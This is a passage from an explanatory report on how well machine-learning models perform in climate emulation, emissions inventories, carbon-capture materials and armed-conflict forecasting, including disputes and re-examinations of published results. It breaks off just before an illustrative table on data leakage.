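The first estimates the change in global average temperature, $\hat{T}_t$, from the total carbon dioxide emitted by year $t$, $x_t$. The second uses $\hat{T}_t$ to estimate the local change in temperature or rainfall, $\hat{y}_{i,t}$, in grid cell $i$, with a separate slope $w_i$ and constant $c_i$ for each cell. If an Arctic cell had a slope of 2 and a constant of zero, 1.5 degrees of global warming would mean 3 degrees of warming there. The method ignores methane, sulphur dioxide and soot, and assumes that each cell responds to global warming in the same way on every emissions path.

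This emulator has about 28,000 parameters, while ClimaX, the network usually cited as the best, has 108 million. The table gives their errors on the 2080–2100 maps, scaled to have no units.

| Yearly quantity | Linear pattern scaling | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Rainfall | 1.87 | 2.19 |
| Heavy rainfall | 2.25 | 2.68 |
| Gap between day and night temperatures | 8.02 | 6.69 |

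ClimaX did better on some global averages and on the gap between day and night temperatures, which depends strongly on the sulphur and soot particles that the linear method leaves out. Each method did better on six of the 12 scores. ClimateBench had already tested a linear method, but gave it the global temperatures from the test simulation itself. That was an unfair advantage, so there had been no proper comparison.

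### Three runs or fifty

The rainfall result surprised Lütjens and colleagues because local rainfall often does not change linearly with global temperature. They suspected that natural variability had affected the ranking. Even with identical emissions, each run of a climate simulation has warm, cold, wet and dry decades at different times, by chance. Averaging $n$ runs reduces this noise to roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its original size, so averaging three runs leaves about 58% of it and averaging 50 leaves about 14%. ClimateBench averages three runs, and in its data the average temperature around Greenland and Iceland still fluctuates by up to 1.5°C.

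The researchers therefore turned to a German climate model with 50 runs of each path. They trained the linear method and a moderately sized neural network on averages of one to 50 runs, and scored both against the average of all 50. The linear method predicted rainfall better with three runs, the two were level at about six, and the network was better with more. The network's advantage with all 50 runs was small, with an error of 0.0748 millimetres a day against 0.0785. The linear method predicted temperature better however many runs they used, and its error with all 50 was 0.099°C against the network's 0.135°C.

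The usual breakdown of expected squared error explains the switch on rainfall:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A straight line cannot follow a curved relationship, so it has some bias however much data it gets, but its variance is low because it changes little from one training set to another. A network can follow the curve, but with only a few runs it also fits the chance wet and dry decades. More runs reduce the network's variance but not the line's bias. With some random sets of three runs, the network scores better than the line on rainfall, so ClimateBench's ranking for rainfall may be partly luck.

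The temperature result looks firmer. Lütjens and colleagues stopped training the network when its error on the test data stopped improving, a mild form of leakage that favours the network, yet it still did worse than linear pattern scaling. So far, deep networks offer little for mapping yearly average temperature. They may be more useful where linear pattern scaling is known to fail, such as for the local effects of air pollution or scenarios in which global temperature overshoots a target and then falls.

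### Warming the oceans by two and four degrees

Other AI climate models simulate the weather itself, for decades at a time. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a neural network that simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps, much like GraphCast. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that computes the large-scale motion of the air from equations and uses a neural network for the rest. Both were trained on the ERA5 reanalysis, and both need someone to supply the sea surface temperature throughout the simulation, as *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) describes for ACE2. In this set-up they can simulate how the atmosphere would respond to warmer oceans, but they cannot project how much the oceans will warm.

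AI climate models reproduce recent climate trends reasonably well. In *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), NeuralGCM matched or beat physics-based models overall on regional trends in temperature and humidity. ACE2 did as well as other models on Arctic warming but did not reproduce the structure of warming near the surface over the oceans.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of eight AI models from six groups, including new versions of ACE2 and NeuralGCM. The developers were supposed to train on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 only, then simulate 1979 to 2024 five times. They were not allowed to use carbon dioxide concentration as an input because it rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and memorise when particular El Niños happened.

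Most of the AI models reproduced the average climate with smaller errors than GFDL-CM4, the one physics-based model in the comparison. But the errors were measured against ERA5, which the AI models were also trained on, and this favours them. Most of the AI models underestimated warming-related trends to some degree, even in the training years, and were too cold in 2015–2024. NeuralGCM captured that decade's faster warming better than ACE2 did. DLESyM, from the University of Washington and Nvidia, also captured it better than ACE2, but its training data ran to June 2016 and so included part of the test period.

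In the hardest test, the developers raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 degrees and then by 4, far outside the training data, and the models' predictions diverged. The true answer is unknown, although physics-based models give a plausible range. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. The networks need a sea temperature even for grid cells on land, so developers fill in a value, and in several models that value stayed the same while the oceans warmed. Still, the models cannot all be right if they agree fairly well about the past but disagree about a warmer world. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore treats a good simulation of recent decades as necessary but not sufficient for a credible climate model.

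### Climate TRACE and American emissions

Climate TRACE, a coalition co-founded by the former US vice-president Al Gore, estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual power plants, roads and other sources around the world, partly with machine learning. Kevin Gurney of Northern Arizona University has twice compared Climate TRACE's US figures with Vulcan, an inventory that his own group builds from government records. Gurney owns shares in CrossWalk Labs, a company that distributes Vulcan.

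The first comparison, *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024), covered power plants. For some plants, Climate TRACE used a machine-learning model to estimate how hard the plant was running from satellite images of the water vapour rising from it. For most, it used no AI. It assumed that the plant ran at the national average rate for its fuel, and multiplied that by the plant's capacity and an emission rate. Vulcan's figures come mainly from smokestack monitors and fuel-use records.

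Gurney's group expresses the gap between a Climate TRACE figure $C$ and a Vulcan figure $V$ relative to the average of the two:

$$d = \frac{C-V}{(C+V)/2}$$

In 2019 the gap between Climate TRACE's and Vulcan's estimates averaged −1.1% for the 65 plants with AI estimates and −50.0% for the 1,726 without. (For a single plant, a gap of −50% means Climate TRACE's estimate is 40% below Vulcan's.) The average for the AI estimates is small because large errors in both directions largely cancel out. Only 28 of the 65 (43%) were within 20% of Vulcan's, though this was still far better than the other method, with 151 of 1,726 (9%).

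Gurney and colleagues mainly blame the national averages. For example, Climate TRACE assumed that gas plants ran at 33% of capacity, but nearly a third of them ran at about 2%. This explains why individual estimates were so far off, but not why they were too low on average, because assuming 33% for a plant that hardly runs overestimates its emissions. When the group updated the comparison in 2026, agreement had improved in some respects and worsened in others.

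The second comparison, between Climate TRACE and Vulcan, led to a public dispute (*Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions*, Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026). Climate TRACE uses two neural networks to estimate the daily traffic on each stretch of road from satellite images and a road map. It multiplies the traffic by the length of the road to get the distance driven, then uses average fuel economy to convert distance into emissions. Vulcan starts from the US Environmental Protection Agency's county estimates, which draw on vehicle registrations, and has an uncertainty of about 14%.

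For 260 urban areas in 2021, Climate TRACE's total was 113 million tonnes of carbon and Vulcan's was 233 million. The average gap was −70.4%, which on the formula above means that Climate TRACE was about 52% below Vulcan. Its total was also about half of Vulcan's. Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* reported that the database was underestimating these emissions by 70%, which most readers will take to mean that 70% of them were missing.

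The main cause was that Climate TRACE multiplied all its traffic estimates by 0.3255 to bring its results into line with a separate global database of national emissions. Before that step, the neural networks' traffic estimates led to distances only about 11% above Vulcan's, on the same measure. Without the factor, Climate TRACE's emissions would have been 37% too high on average, partly because it assumed higher fuel use per mile than Vulcan does. An earlier version that didn't use the factor was 63% too high.

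Climate TRACE (2026) replied that Gurney's group had used faulty data from a two-month period. It said a bug had entered its cities dataset in late March 2025, and that it had published corrected figures that May, months before the group submitted the paper. It said the average difference from Vulcan had since been 6–7% for cities and no more than 1.4% for counties and the whole country. It also complained that the researchers had not discussed their results with it before publication. Gurney and colleagues report that Climate TRACE did not answer several enquiries about its methods. Climate TRACE's reply does not make clear whether the bug was the scaling factor.

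Before that reply, Climate TRACE's co-founder Gavin McCormick had pointed out, in Gizmodo's *This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims*, that its figure for all US road transport was 1.5 billion tonnes, close to the official 1.45 billion. This is a weak defence of the city figures, which can be wrong even if the national total is right. The correction is a stronger defence because, if it holds up, Climate TRACE had already replaced the faulty data that the 2026 paper describes, and the paper provides little evidence about the current figures.

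### OpenDAC and the 135 materials

Direct air capture removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air, usually by passing the air over a material that binds the gas. One candidate is metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals of metal atoms linked by organic molecules. The material must bind carbon dioxide strongly, and more strongly than it binds water, because air contains far more water vapour than carbon dioxide.

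Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology built the OpenDAC database to help find such materials. In *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2024) placed carbon dioxide and water molecules inside thousands of crystal structures and computed the energies with quantum chemistry. Meta reports nearly 40 million calculations for 8,400 materials. The team then trained neural networks on the results to make similar predictions much faster.

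Of 5,961 defect-free frameworks in the database, 135 appeared to bind carbon dioxide more strongly than water and with an energy of more than 50 kilojoules per mole. Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025), in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset”*, repeated the search on structures from the same source and found only one material that qualified, which was not among the 135. They had left out frameworks with 500 or more atoms in the repeating unit and some with awkward electronic structures, so the two counts do not cover quite the same set.

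Errors in the crystal structures were part of the problem. A checking program flagged about 40% of the source structures as electrically charged, which a real crystal cannot be. Some lacked hydrogen atoms. *MOFChecker*, the paper that describes the program, reports that its developers checked 300 flagged structures by hand and found that the program was right about 92% of them.

The other problem was a subtraction. The binding energy is

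$$E_{\text{bind}} = E_{\text{crystal+gas}} - E_{\text{crystal}} - E_{\text{gas}}$$

and a more negative value means stronger binding. The calculation for the empty crystal looks for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, but it can get stuck in one that is merely lower than its neighbours. Adding a gas molecule can knock the crystal out of that arrangement and into a better one, and the subtraction then credits the improvement to the gas. If the true binding energy is −30 and the recorded energy of the empty crystal is 25 too high, the result is −55, and a mediocre material passes the test.

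Jin and colleagues removed the gas molecule, let the empty crystal settle again, and used the lowest energy they found. Their binding energies for carbon dioxide ranged from −50 to −10 kilojoules per mole, a range typical of experiments. OpenDAC's ranged from −100 to 75 for the same set. A neural network trained on OpenDAC's values will also learn their errors, so Jin and colleagues called for retraining.

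In the Financial Times' *Meta's AI climate tool raised false hope of CO₂ removal, scientists say*, Meta defended the calculations as valid and useful for training models, and said it had only called the materials promising and worth a closer look. A.J. Medford of Georgia Tech said the team had not aimed to conclusively identify new materials.

The team has since accepted much of the criticism in practice. In *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025) let the empty crystals settle again after removing the gas, much as Jin and colleagues had done. Typical binding energies weakened by more than 0.1 electronvolts, or about 10 kilojoules per mole, and the team now tells users to replace the 2023 values with the new ones. However, it kept the flagged structures because it doubts that the checking program's rules are a valid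 test of quality, and it offers a filtered version of the data for anyone who disagrees.

Its own results give some support to filtering. On the main test, a network trained on all the data was very slightly more accurate than one trained on the filtered data. But on a separate set of 59 frameworks that change shape when gas enters, the network trained on all the data predicted binding energies less accurately than guessing the average every time, while the one trained on filtered data explained about half of the variation.

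## How well can models forecast armed conflict?

Conflict models are fairly good at forecasting where existing wars will continue but poor at forecasting where new ones will start. This limits their value for early warning, because aid agencies and foreign ministries already know where the current wars are. VIEWS, which forecasts deaths, and CAST, which forecasts violent events, both rely heavily on data about recent violence.

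### VIEWS: deaths per month

Each month, the VIEWS team adds the latest Uppsala death counts to its data on past violence. Several machine-learning models use the newest data to estimate future deaths, and the team combines their estimates into a single forecast. The forecasts cover every country and extend up to three years ahead, according to Uppsala University's *VIEWS* page.

The team also forecasts deaths for individual grid cells, but only in Africa and the Middle East. In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the system's funders, the team explains that its database dates from 2020–21 and would need extensive rewriting to support a worldwide grid.

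VIEWS publishes an average over possible futures, so its forecast can look too low for a war that is still going on. It forecasts 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine for 2026, less than half of the 59,600 that Uppsala had already recorded there in 2025, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025). The forecast is lower partly because the average includes futures in which the war ends. The VIEWS team acknowledges that its forecasts tend to be conservative.

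The forecasts also change quickly when the level of violence changes. VIEWS's forecast of deaths in Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month as the war there worsened.

In its announcement of these forecasts, carried by ReliefWeb, PRIO calls the system's track record strong because it identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. PRIO does not give the score for a baseline, such as repeating the previous year's list. That baseline would probably do well too, since most of the deadliest wars last longer than a year.

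It is also hard to find out whether the forecasts improve decisions. PRIO reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use them for internal planning, but that the team rarely learns how because the subject is politically sensitive.

### CAST: violent events every four weeks

ACLED pays about 150 researchers to record political violence around the world. Its forecasting system, CAST, predicts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians will occur. A battle counts as one event whether it kills nobody or a hundred people.

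Every week, according to its *CAST methodology*, ACLED counts the events in each province over the four weeks ending on the latest Friday and over each earlier four-week period back to January 2018. The inputs include recent violence in the province and its neighbours, protests, which kinds of armed group have been fighting each other, and any peace agreements in the past six months. They also include population, infant mortality and measures of political institutions, which change more slowly. CAST then forecasts the next six four-week periods.

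ACLED's forecasts come from gradient-boosted decision trees. Small trees are built one after another, and each corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. ACLED uses the Tweedie loss function, which suits counts that are usually zero and occasionally large.

CAST makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, and these need not add up. Suppose it forecasts 10, 6 and 4 battles for a country's three provinces, which makes 20, but 26 for the country as a whole. ACLED adjusts all the forecasts by as little as possible until they agree. If every adjustment counted equally, each province would go up by 1.5 and the country would come down by 1.5:

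$$11.5 + 7.5 + 5.5 = 24.5$$

In practice ACLED weights the adjustments. It also makes the three types of event add up to the total for organised violence.

ACLED gives each forecast a high and a low scenario based on CAST's past errors in that place. It reruns CAST on earlier periods, records how far off each forecast would have been, and finds a range that contains a chosen share of those errors, such as 95%. If that range runs from 8 events too many to 20 too few, a forecast of 30 gets a low scenario of 22 and a high one of 50. This method is sensible for a province with a long record of violence. But if a province has been quiet since 2018, the past errors will all be small, so even the high scenario is likely to be close to zero just before a war begins.

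ACLED's chief data scientist, Katayoun Kishi, says that CAST works well where good data exist. ACLED's example, reported in The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, is the Brazilian state of Ceará, where CAST correctly forecast two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. This is weak evidence because it is one exact match among thousands of forecasts, and criminal groups were already fighting in Ceará. Outside researchers have also reviewed CAST's methods.

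### The hard problem

Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, measured how much easier it is to forecast violence in places with a recent history of it. They used Uppsala's monthly data for countries and counted any month with at least one death as a month of conflict. They counted any return to violence after a peaceful spell as an onset, which gave them 2,112 onsets.

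Immediately after fighting stops, the risk that it will restart is close to 40%. The risk then falls steadily, and almost 90% of onsets come within two years of the previous conflict. For countries at peace for more than two years, the risk is about 0.5% a month, and after ten years it is about 0.2%. Researchers call this pattern the conflict trap. Forecasting a relapse is fairly easy but tells policymakers little they don't already know. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting an outbreak in a country without recent violence the "hard problem".

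Because the risk is so low, even a model that is good by most standards can give mostly false alarms. Suppose conflict breaks out in 5 of 1,000 months in peaceful countries, and a model warns of 80% of the outbreaks but gives a false alarm in 5% of the months that stay peaceful. It would correctly warn of 4 outbreaks and give about 50 false alarms in the other 995 months. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are right, would be about 7%.

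In general, if $b$ is the share of months with an onset, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of peaceful months with a false alarm, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

The table applies the same model, with the same recall and false alarm rate, to the three levels of risk that Mueller and Rauh found.

| Situation | Onsets per 1,000 months | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
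|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a conflict | 400 | 320 | 30 | 91% |
| More than two years later | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| More than ten years later | 2 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |

A developer who tests a model mostly on countries with recent fighting can report high precision, even though the same model will give mostly false alarms in peaceful countries. For half the warnings to be right where the risk of conflict is 0.5%, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.4% without reducing recall.

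Accuracy, the share of all months that a model gets right, is a particularly poor measure here. The model in the example is right in about 95% of months, but a forecast of "always peace" would be right in 99.5% without ever predicting conflict.

A precision of 7% is not necessarily useless, though. A warning still means that the risk is about 15 times higher than usual, which may justify a cheap precaution. Mueller and Rauh analyse this as a problem of minimising the total cost of conflicts and interventions. In a simplified version, an intervention is worthwhile if

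$$p\,e\,C > c$$

where $p$ is the probability of conflict after a warning, $e$ is the chance that the intervention prevents it, $C$ is the cost of the conflict and $c$ is the cost of the intervention. With a precision of 7.4% and an intervention that works half the time, the conflict must cost at least 27 times as much as the intervention. A diplomatic visit would easily meet that condition if it really worked half the time, but a large peacekeeping force might not. Policymakers should therefore choose the cut-off for a warning according to what they plan to do about it.

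Mueller and Rauh also tried to solve the hard problem with news. They reduced more than four million newspaper articles to a set of topics and gave a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) each topic's share of the coverage, along with the country's history of conflict. The trees tended to split the data by past violence first and to use the news mainly to distinguish among countries without any. Some useful signals came from topics unrelated to violence, such as trade and business, which made up a smaller share of the news before some outbreaks. Mueller and Rauh report that combining news with conflict history could forecast some onsets even in countries that had been at peace for more than ten years.

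Commodity prices, which feature in much recent research on the causes of war, did not forecast outbreaks well. A factor can make war more likely and still be of little use for predicting the month it will begin.

More detailed data may not help much either. Bazzi and others, in a study that Mueller and Rauh cite, used unusually rich local data on Colombia and Indonesia. Their models can identify where violence persists, but they "poorly predict new outbreaks or escalations of violence". An agency could use such forecasts to decide where to keep an office, but not when to send supplies.

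### The UN's 2022 review

In 2022, OCHA's leaders wanted to know whether the agency could use conflict forecasts to release money, as it did with climate triggers. Seth Caldwell reviewed the research for the OCHA Centre for Humanitarian Data and concluded that conflict models alone should not drive anticipatory action. Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, was among those who reviewed his draft.

The history of conflict provides most of the models' predictive power. The review's main example is a model from the Water, Peace and Security partnership, which Kuzma and others described in 2020. It uses water data along with other predictors, and the review compares it with a simple model that uses only ongoing conflict.

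| Measure | Ongoing conflict only | Water, Peace and Security |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better) | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.084 |

The precision–recall curve shows a model's precision and recall at every cut-off. The area under it is 1 for a perfect model and roughly equal to the share of cases that are conflicts for a model that guesses at random. This measure ignores correct forecasts of peace, so a model can't score well just by predicting peace in stable countries. The Brier score measures the error of the forecast probabilities. The comparison also used other measures, but these two are among the more informative for rare events.

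Another reason was that models predicted onsets poorly. The review reproduces a graph from Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, who compared nine years of published forecasts with what happened. The precision–recall curves are much lower for onsets than for all conflict. This is stronger evidence than most tests on past data, because the modellers published their forecasts before the events and could not adjust the model afterwards. The review found the same weakness in newer models, including some that used newspaper text, and in forecasts of genocide and coups. It found some promise in one model that used Wikipedia data and did better on outbreaks in peaceful places.

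Caldwell concluded from these results that, until complex models clearly beat ongoing conflict as a predictor, an agency would reach more of the people who need help, now and in the future, by sending aid to places where there is already fighting. Floods are different, because where it is flooded today does not predict where it will flood next month.

A third reason was that predicted deaths have no clear link to humanitarian need.

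The review concluded that models that give a yes/no answer are not good enough for anticipatory action. It reached no conclusion about models that give a probability or a number of deaths. Few developers had tested whether their probabilities were well calibrated, especially for onsets. The review also doubted that probabilities could be used in a system that needs a definite threshold. For example, if an agency acts whenever a well-calibrated model gives a probability of exactly 50%, half of its actions will be false alarms.

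This last objection seems less serious than the others, because weather triggers have the same problem. OCHA's own trigger for typhoons in the Philippines released money if there was more than a 50% chance that the storm would damage 80,000 houses. A more important problem is that a conflict model's probabilities are unlikely to rise that high before a new war, because the risk in peaceful countries is low.

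The review recommended that developers focus on how conflict changes and how it affects people, combine many predictors without committing to one theory of war, and publish full tests. It also suggested adding local data and human forecasters' judgement.

### Two competitions

The VIEWS team has organised two competitions that test many models on the same task. Entrants in the first had until September 2020 to forecast how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021.

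The organisers' first account was encouraging. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) reported in *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* that models could predict changes better than a baseline, and that a combination of all the entries was significantly better than the average entry. The second result is easy to achieve, at least for squared error, because the squared error of an average forecast can never be greater than the average squared error of the individual forecasts.

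*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) gives a later, less favourable account. It reports that a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures, and that even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks of conflict in peaceful places. The two accounts are compatible if only a few good entries beat the baseline.

For the newer competition, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, based on data up to April 2024. They also made forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. This time the organisers asked for probabilities of different numbers of deaths, because a single number can hide the risk of a massacre. For example, a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths.

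The main score was the continuous ranked probability score. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability of $x$ deaths or fewer, and $y$ people die, the score is

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\right)^2dx$$

where the bold 1 stands for one if $x$ is at least $y$ and for zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives all its probability to one number scores the distance between that number and the truth. So a forecast of "no deaths" scores exactly the number of people who die.

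Before looking at the entries, it is worth seeing how well some very simple forecasts did. The table shows the average scores for countries.

| Baseline | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last known month | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| The country's own last 12 known months | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
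| Months drawn at random from all countries | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

The organisers call the third baseline "conflictology". It treats the death tolls from the previous 12 months as equally likely outcomes for every month of the coming year. If a country had no deaths in nine of those months, the forecast gives a 75% chance of no deaths in each month. The forecasts for every month of 2018, for example, use the death tolls from November 2016 to October 2017 (*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, 2025).

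A forecast of no change can fail when a war ends as well as when one starts. The "same as last month" baseline did very badly in 2023. Its last known month was October 2022, when Ethiopia's war in Tigray was near its deadliest. The baseline was probably forecasting that killing at that rate would continue throughout 2023, but the two sides agreed in early November 2022 to stop fighting.

Simple forecasts are even harder to beat for grid cells, because 99% of the monthly values are zero. A forecast of no deaths anywhere averaged 0.45, the same as the version of conflictology that also used neighbouring cells. An example from Hegre and colleagues helps explain how the scoring contributes to this. A forecast with a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths scores 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people do. A forecast of no deaths scores 0 and 101 in the same two cases. The 10%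 warning improves the average score only if the true risk is above 5%, and the monthly risk in a peaceful place is usually far lower. A model therefore gains from such warnings only if it can pick out the few places where the risk is high.

PRIO published the standings in February 2025, partway through the forecasting period. Conflictology, which uses a list of the past year's deaths as its forecast, was ahead of all thirteen research teams using modern machine learning, for both countries and grid cells. The closest entry for countries was a model by Randahl and Vegelius that estimates how likely a country is to move between states of conflict. The closest for grid cells was the tree-based model from *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*.

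The organisers added conflictology after the competition had started, so they did not count it as an official baseline. One team, Drauz and Becker, had independently entered a model based on the same idea. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), the preprint that set out the rules and entries, describes their model as by definition unable to predict a change in trend. A forecaster could therefore rank first without predicting any new wars. This reflects the scoring as much as the models, because an average over all places mostly rewards correct forecasts of continuing war and continuing peace. Anyone interested in onsets needs to score them separately.

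### Ethiopia, Ukraine and Sudan

Three large wars since 2020 would have been good tests of early warning. In each case the evidence is thinner than one would like.

The war in Tigray began in November 2020, during the period covered by the earlier VIEWS competition, whose entrants had submitted their forecasts by September. The competition's average scores do not show whether any entry predicted more deaths in Ethiopia, but most entries scored worse than a forecast of no change. The organisers wrote afterwards that sophisticated models still failed to predict changes in the number of deaths.

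VIEWS seems to have had no forecast for Ukraine before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. A month earlier, Hegre, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting armed conflict in the Sahel*, described it as a system for Africa and the Middle East. Its developers had chosen to cover regions with many recent conflicts, so making the model more accurate would not have produced a forecast for Ukraine.

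The later competition's Conflictology baseline gives some idea of how a forecast from past violence would have done. The forecasts for 2022 used data only up to October 2021, when there was limited fighting in eastern Ukraine. Conflictology scored 124.0 that year, slightly worse than the 121.0 for the "no deaths anywhere" baseline. Of the ten largest errors that "no deaths" made in a single country and month between 2018 and 2023, nine were for Ethiopia or Ukraine. Two wars can therefore determine the average score, and a model could forecast well almost everywhere else but improve its score very little.

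Conflict deaths have remained just as concentrated since then. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which describes a newer forecasting model, counts no deaths in most countries between August 2024 and July 2025 but 57,166 in Ukraine, more than three times as many as in any other country.

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces went to war in April 2023. Conflictology could not have predicted the war, because its forecast for 2023 consisted of death counts up to October 2022. VIEWS correctly named six of the ten deadliest countries of 2023, but PRIO's announcement does not list the six, so it is unclear whether Sudan was among them. The later Sudan forecast, which more than doubled within a month, was made more than two years into the war.

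### Newer models

Developers have kept improving the models, mostly by extracting more information from records of past violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) introduces HydraNet, a neural network that learns how violence spreads over space and time without using political or economic data. The 2020 version of VIEWS used many such predictors, yet HydraNet outperformed it on all three types of violence that both systems forecast, as measured by average precision (a summary of the precision–recall curve).

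This supports the UN review's conclusion that past violence provides most of the predictive power. Average precision over all conflict depends mainly on places where there is already fighting, so it does not show progress in forecasting onsets. HydraNet was also compared with a model that was five years old.

Another model, ShapeFinder, is designed to make forecasts less blurred. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares its forecast with that of VIEWS for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked like a smoothed copy of the previous year's deaths. It showed 19 grid cells with more than seven deaths, while ShapeFinder's showed eight. The actual number was seven. An aid agency with few staff could prepare for eight places more easily than for 19. But this is one example, from the paper that introduces ShapeFinder. Because the region has a long-running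 war, the example is evidence of better forecasts of where existing violence will be worst.

Language models have brought new interest to the field, and some questions in ForecastBench, a test of general-purpose forecasting models, use ACLED's data. RAND, a think-tank, completed an AI forecasting system in February 2026 and tried it on Iran at The Economist's request. The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, which was higher than many experts would have said. This forecast alone cannot show how good the system is, because a 20% chance is compatible with either outcome. A proper test would need many such questions, including many about countries at peace. RAND's staff had not checked the inputs or the result, which they would normally do for a government client.

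Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist in spring 2026 that his team finds three public models useful, including VIEWS and CAST, but only once fighting is under way. He said all the models appear unreliable for new conflicts. He thinks the data often miss what triggers a crisis. For example, a change in how people perceive inequality may matter more than a rise in inequality itself, and economic indicators would record only the rise. This is one user's judgement, but it agrees with the test results.

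Aid agencies are nevertheless moving towards using conflict forecasts to release money. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has hired the VIEWS team to develop a conflict index for a fund that would pay out before a food crisis. PRIO described the fund as still in research and development in its report on 2025. The World Food Programme says it is building its own system, which combines several models to forecast conflict and displacement in places already short of food. Many of those places have had years of fighting, so the agencies may be able to use the models where the models work best. The agencies would still need to show that the forecasts direct money better than a list of current wars would.

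## Why have promising test results collapsed on re-examination?

In the VIEWS competitions, where teams forecast months that had not happened yet, few models beat a simple baseline. Yet some researchers who tested their own models on past wars reported almost perfect scores in leading political science journals. When other researchers reran those tests, they found errors that had made the models look much better than they were. A well-known earthquake model was also found to be no better than a far simpler one.

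### A near-perfect forecast of civil war

In *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (2016), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues reported that a random forest predicted the start of civil wars far better than logistic regression. Logistic regression, the older standard method, multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The data covered 7,140 country-years (one country in one year), and a civil war began in only 116.

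The team compared the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of war to a randomly chosen country-year in which a war began than to a randomly chosen one in which none did. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The random forest scored 0.91, and three logistic models from earlier research scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

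Wang (2018), in a comment also called *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, noticed that the area under the curve in the paper's graph was 0.97, not the reported 0.91. The 0.91 came from cross-validation, in which the team divided the data into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. For the graph, however, they had trained the model on all the data and tested it on the same data. When Wang redrew the graphs using cross-validation, the random forest missed a substantial number of wars that it had seemed to predict. It also gave an average probability of war of 33.6%, about 20 times the true frequency.

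In *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*, a second pair of critics, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, trained the model on data from 1945–1989 and tested it on 1990–2000. The area under its precision–recall curve was 0.43 on the training data and 0.07 on the later years. They also made up a dataset of 2,000 cases with 90 predictors unrelated to the outcome, so no model could do better than guessing. A random forest still got high scores when they tested it on its own training data.

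The 2016 paper included a separate test on wars after 2000. Neunhoeffer and Sternberg found that the published code for this test drew 737 probabilities at random from the model's output for the training data and matched them with the later country-years, so it made no forecasts for those years.

In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2018), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues admitted that the graphs were wrong. They said a team member had posted the wrong code and later lost parts of the original code and data. They rebuilt the test, got similar results and stood by their conclusion. To support it, they cited Wang, who had got an even higher AUC (0.94) from other tree-based models, and Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), who also favoured random forests over logistic regression.

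### How filling in missing data leaked the answer

This support was weaker than it looked, because Wang's study and Colaresi and Mahmood's study both used a dataset that Muchlinski's team had prepared. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) found leakage in all three studies, meaning that information from the test data had reached the model during training or preparation.

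The leak came from the way the team filled in missing values. The paper did not report that over 95% of the values in its test data for the years after 2000 were missing. Of the 90 variables, 70 had no values at all in that data. The team put the training and test data into one table and ran a program that estimated each missing value from the other columns, including the one that recorded whether a war had begun.

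The table below uses invented data to show why this matters. It has one predictor, farm exports as a percentage of GDP, which is missing for both test countries.

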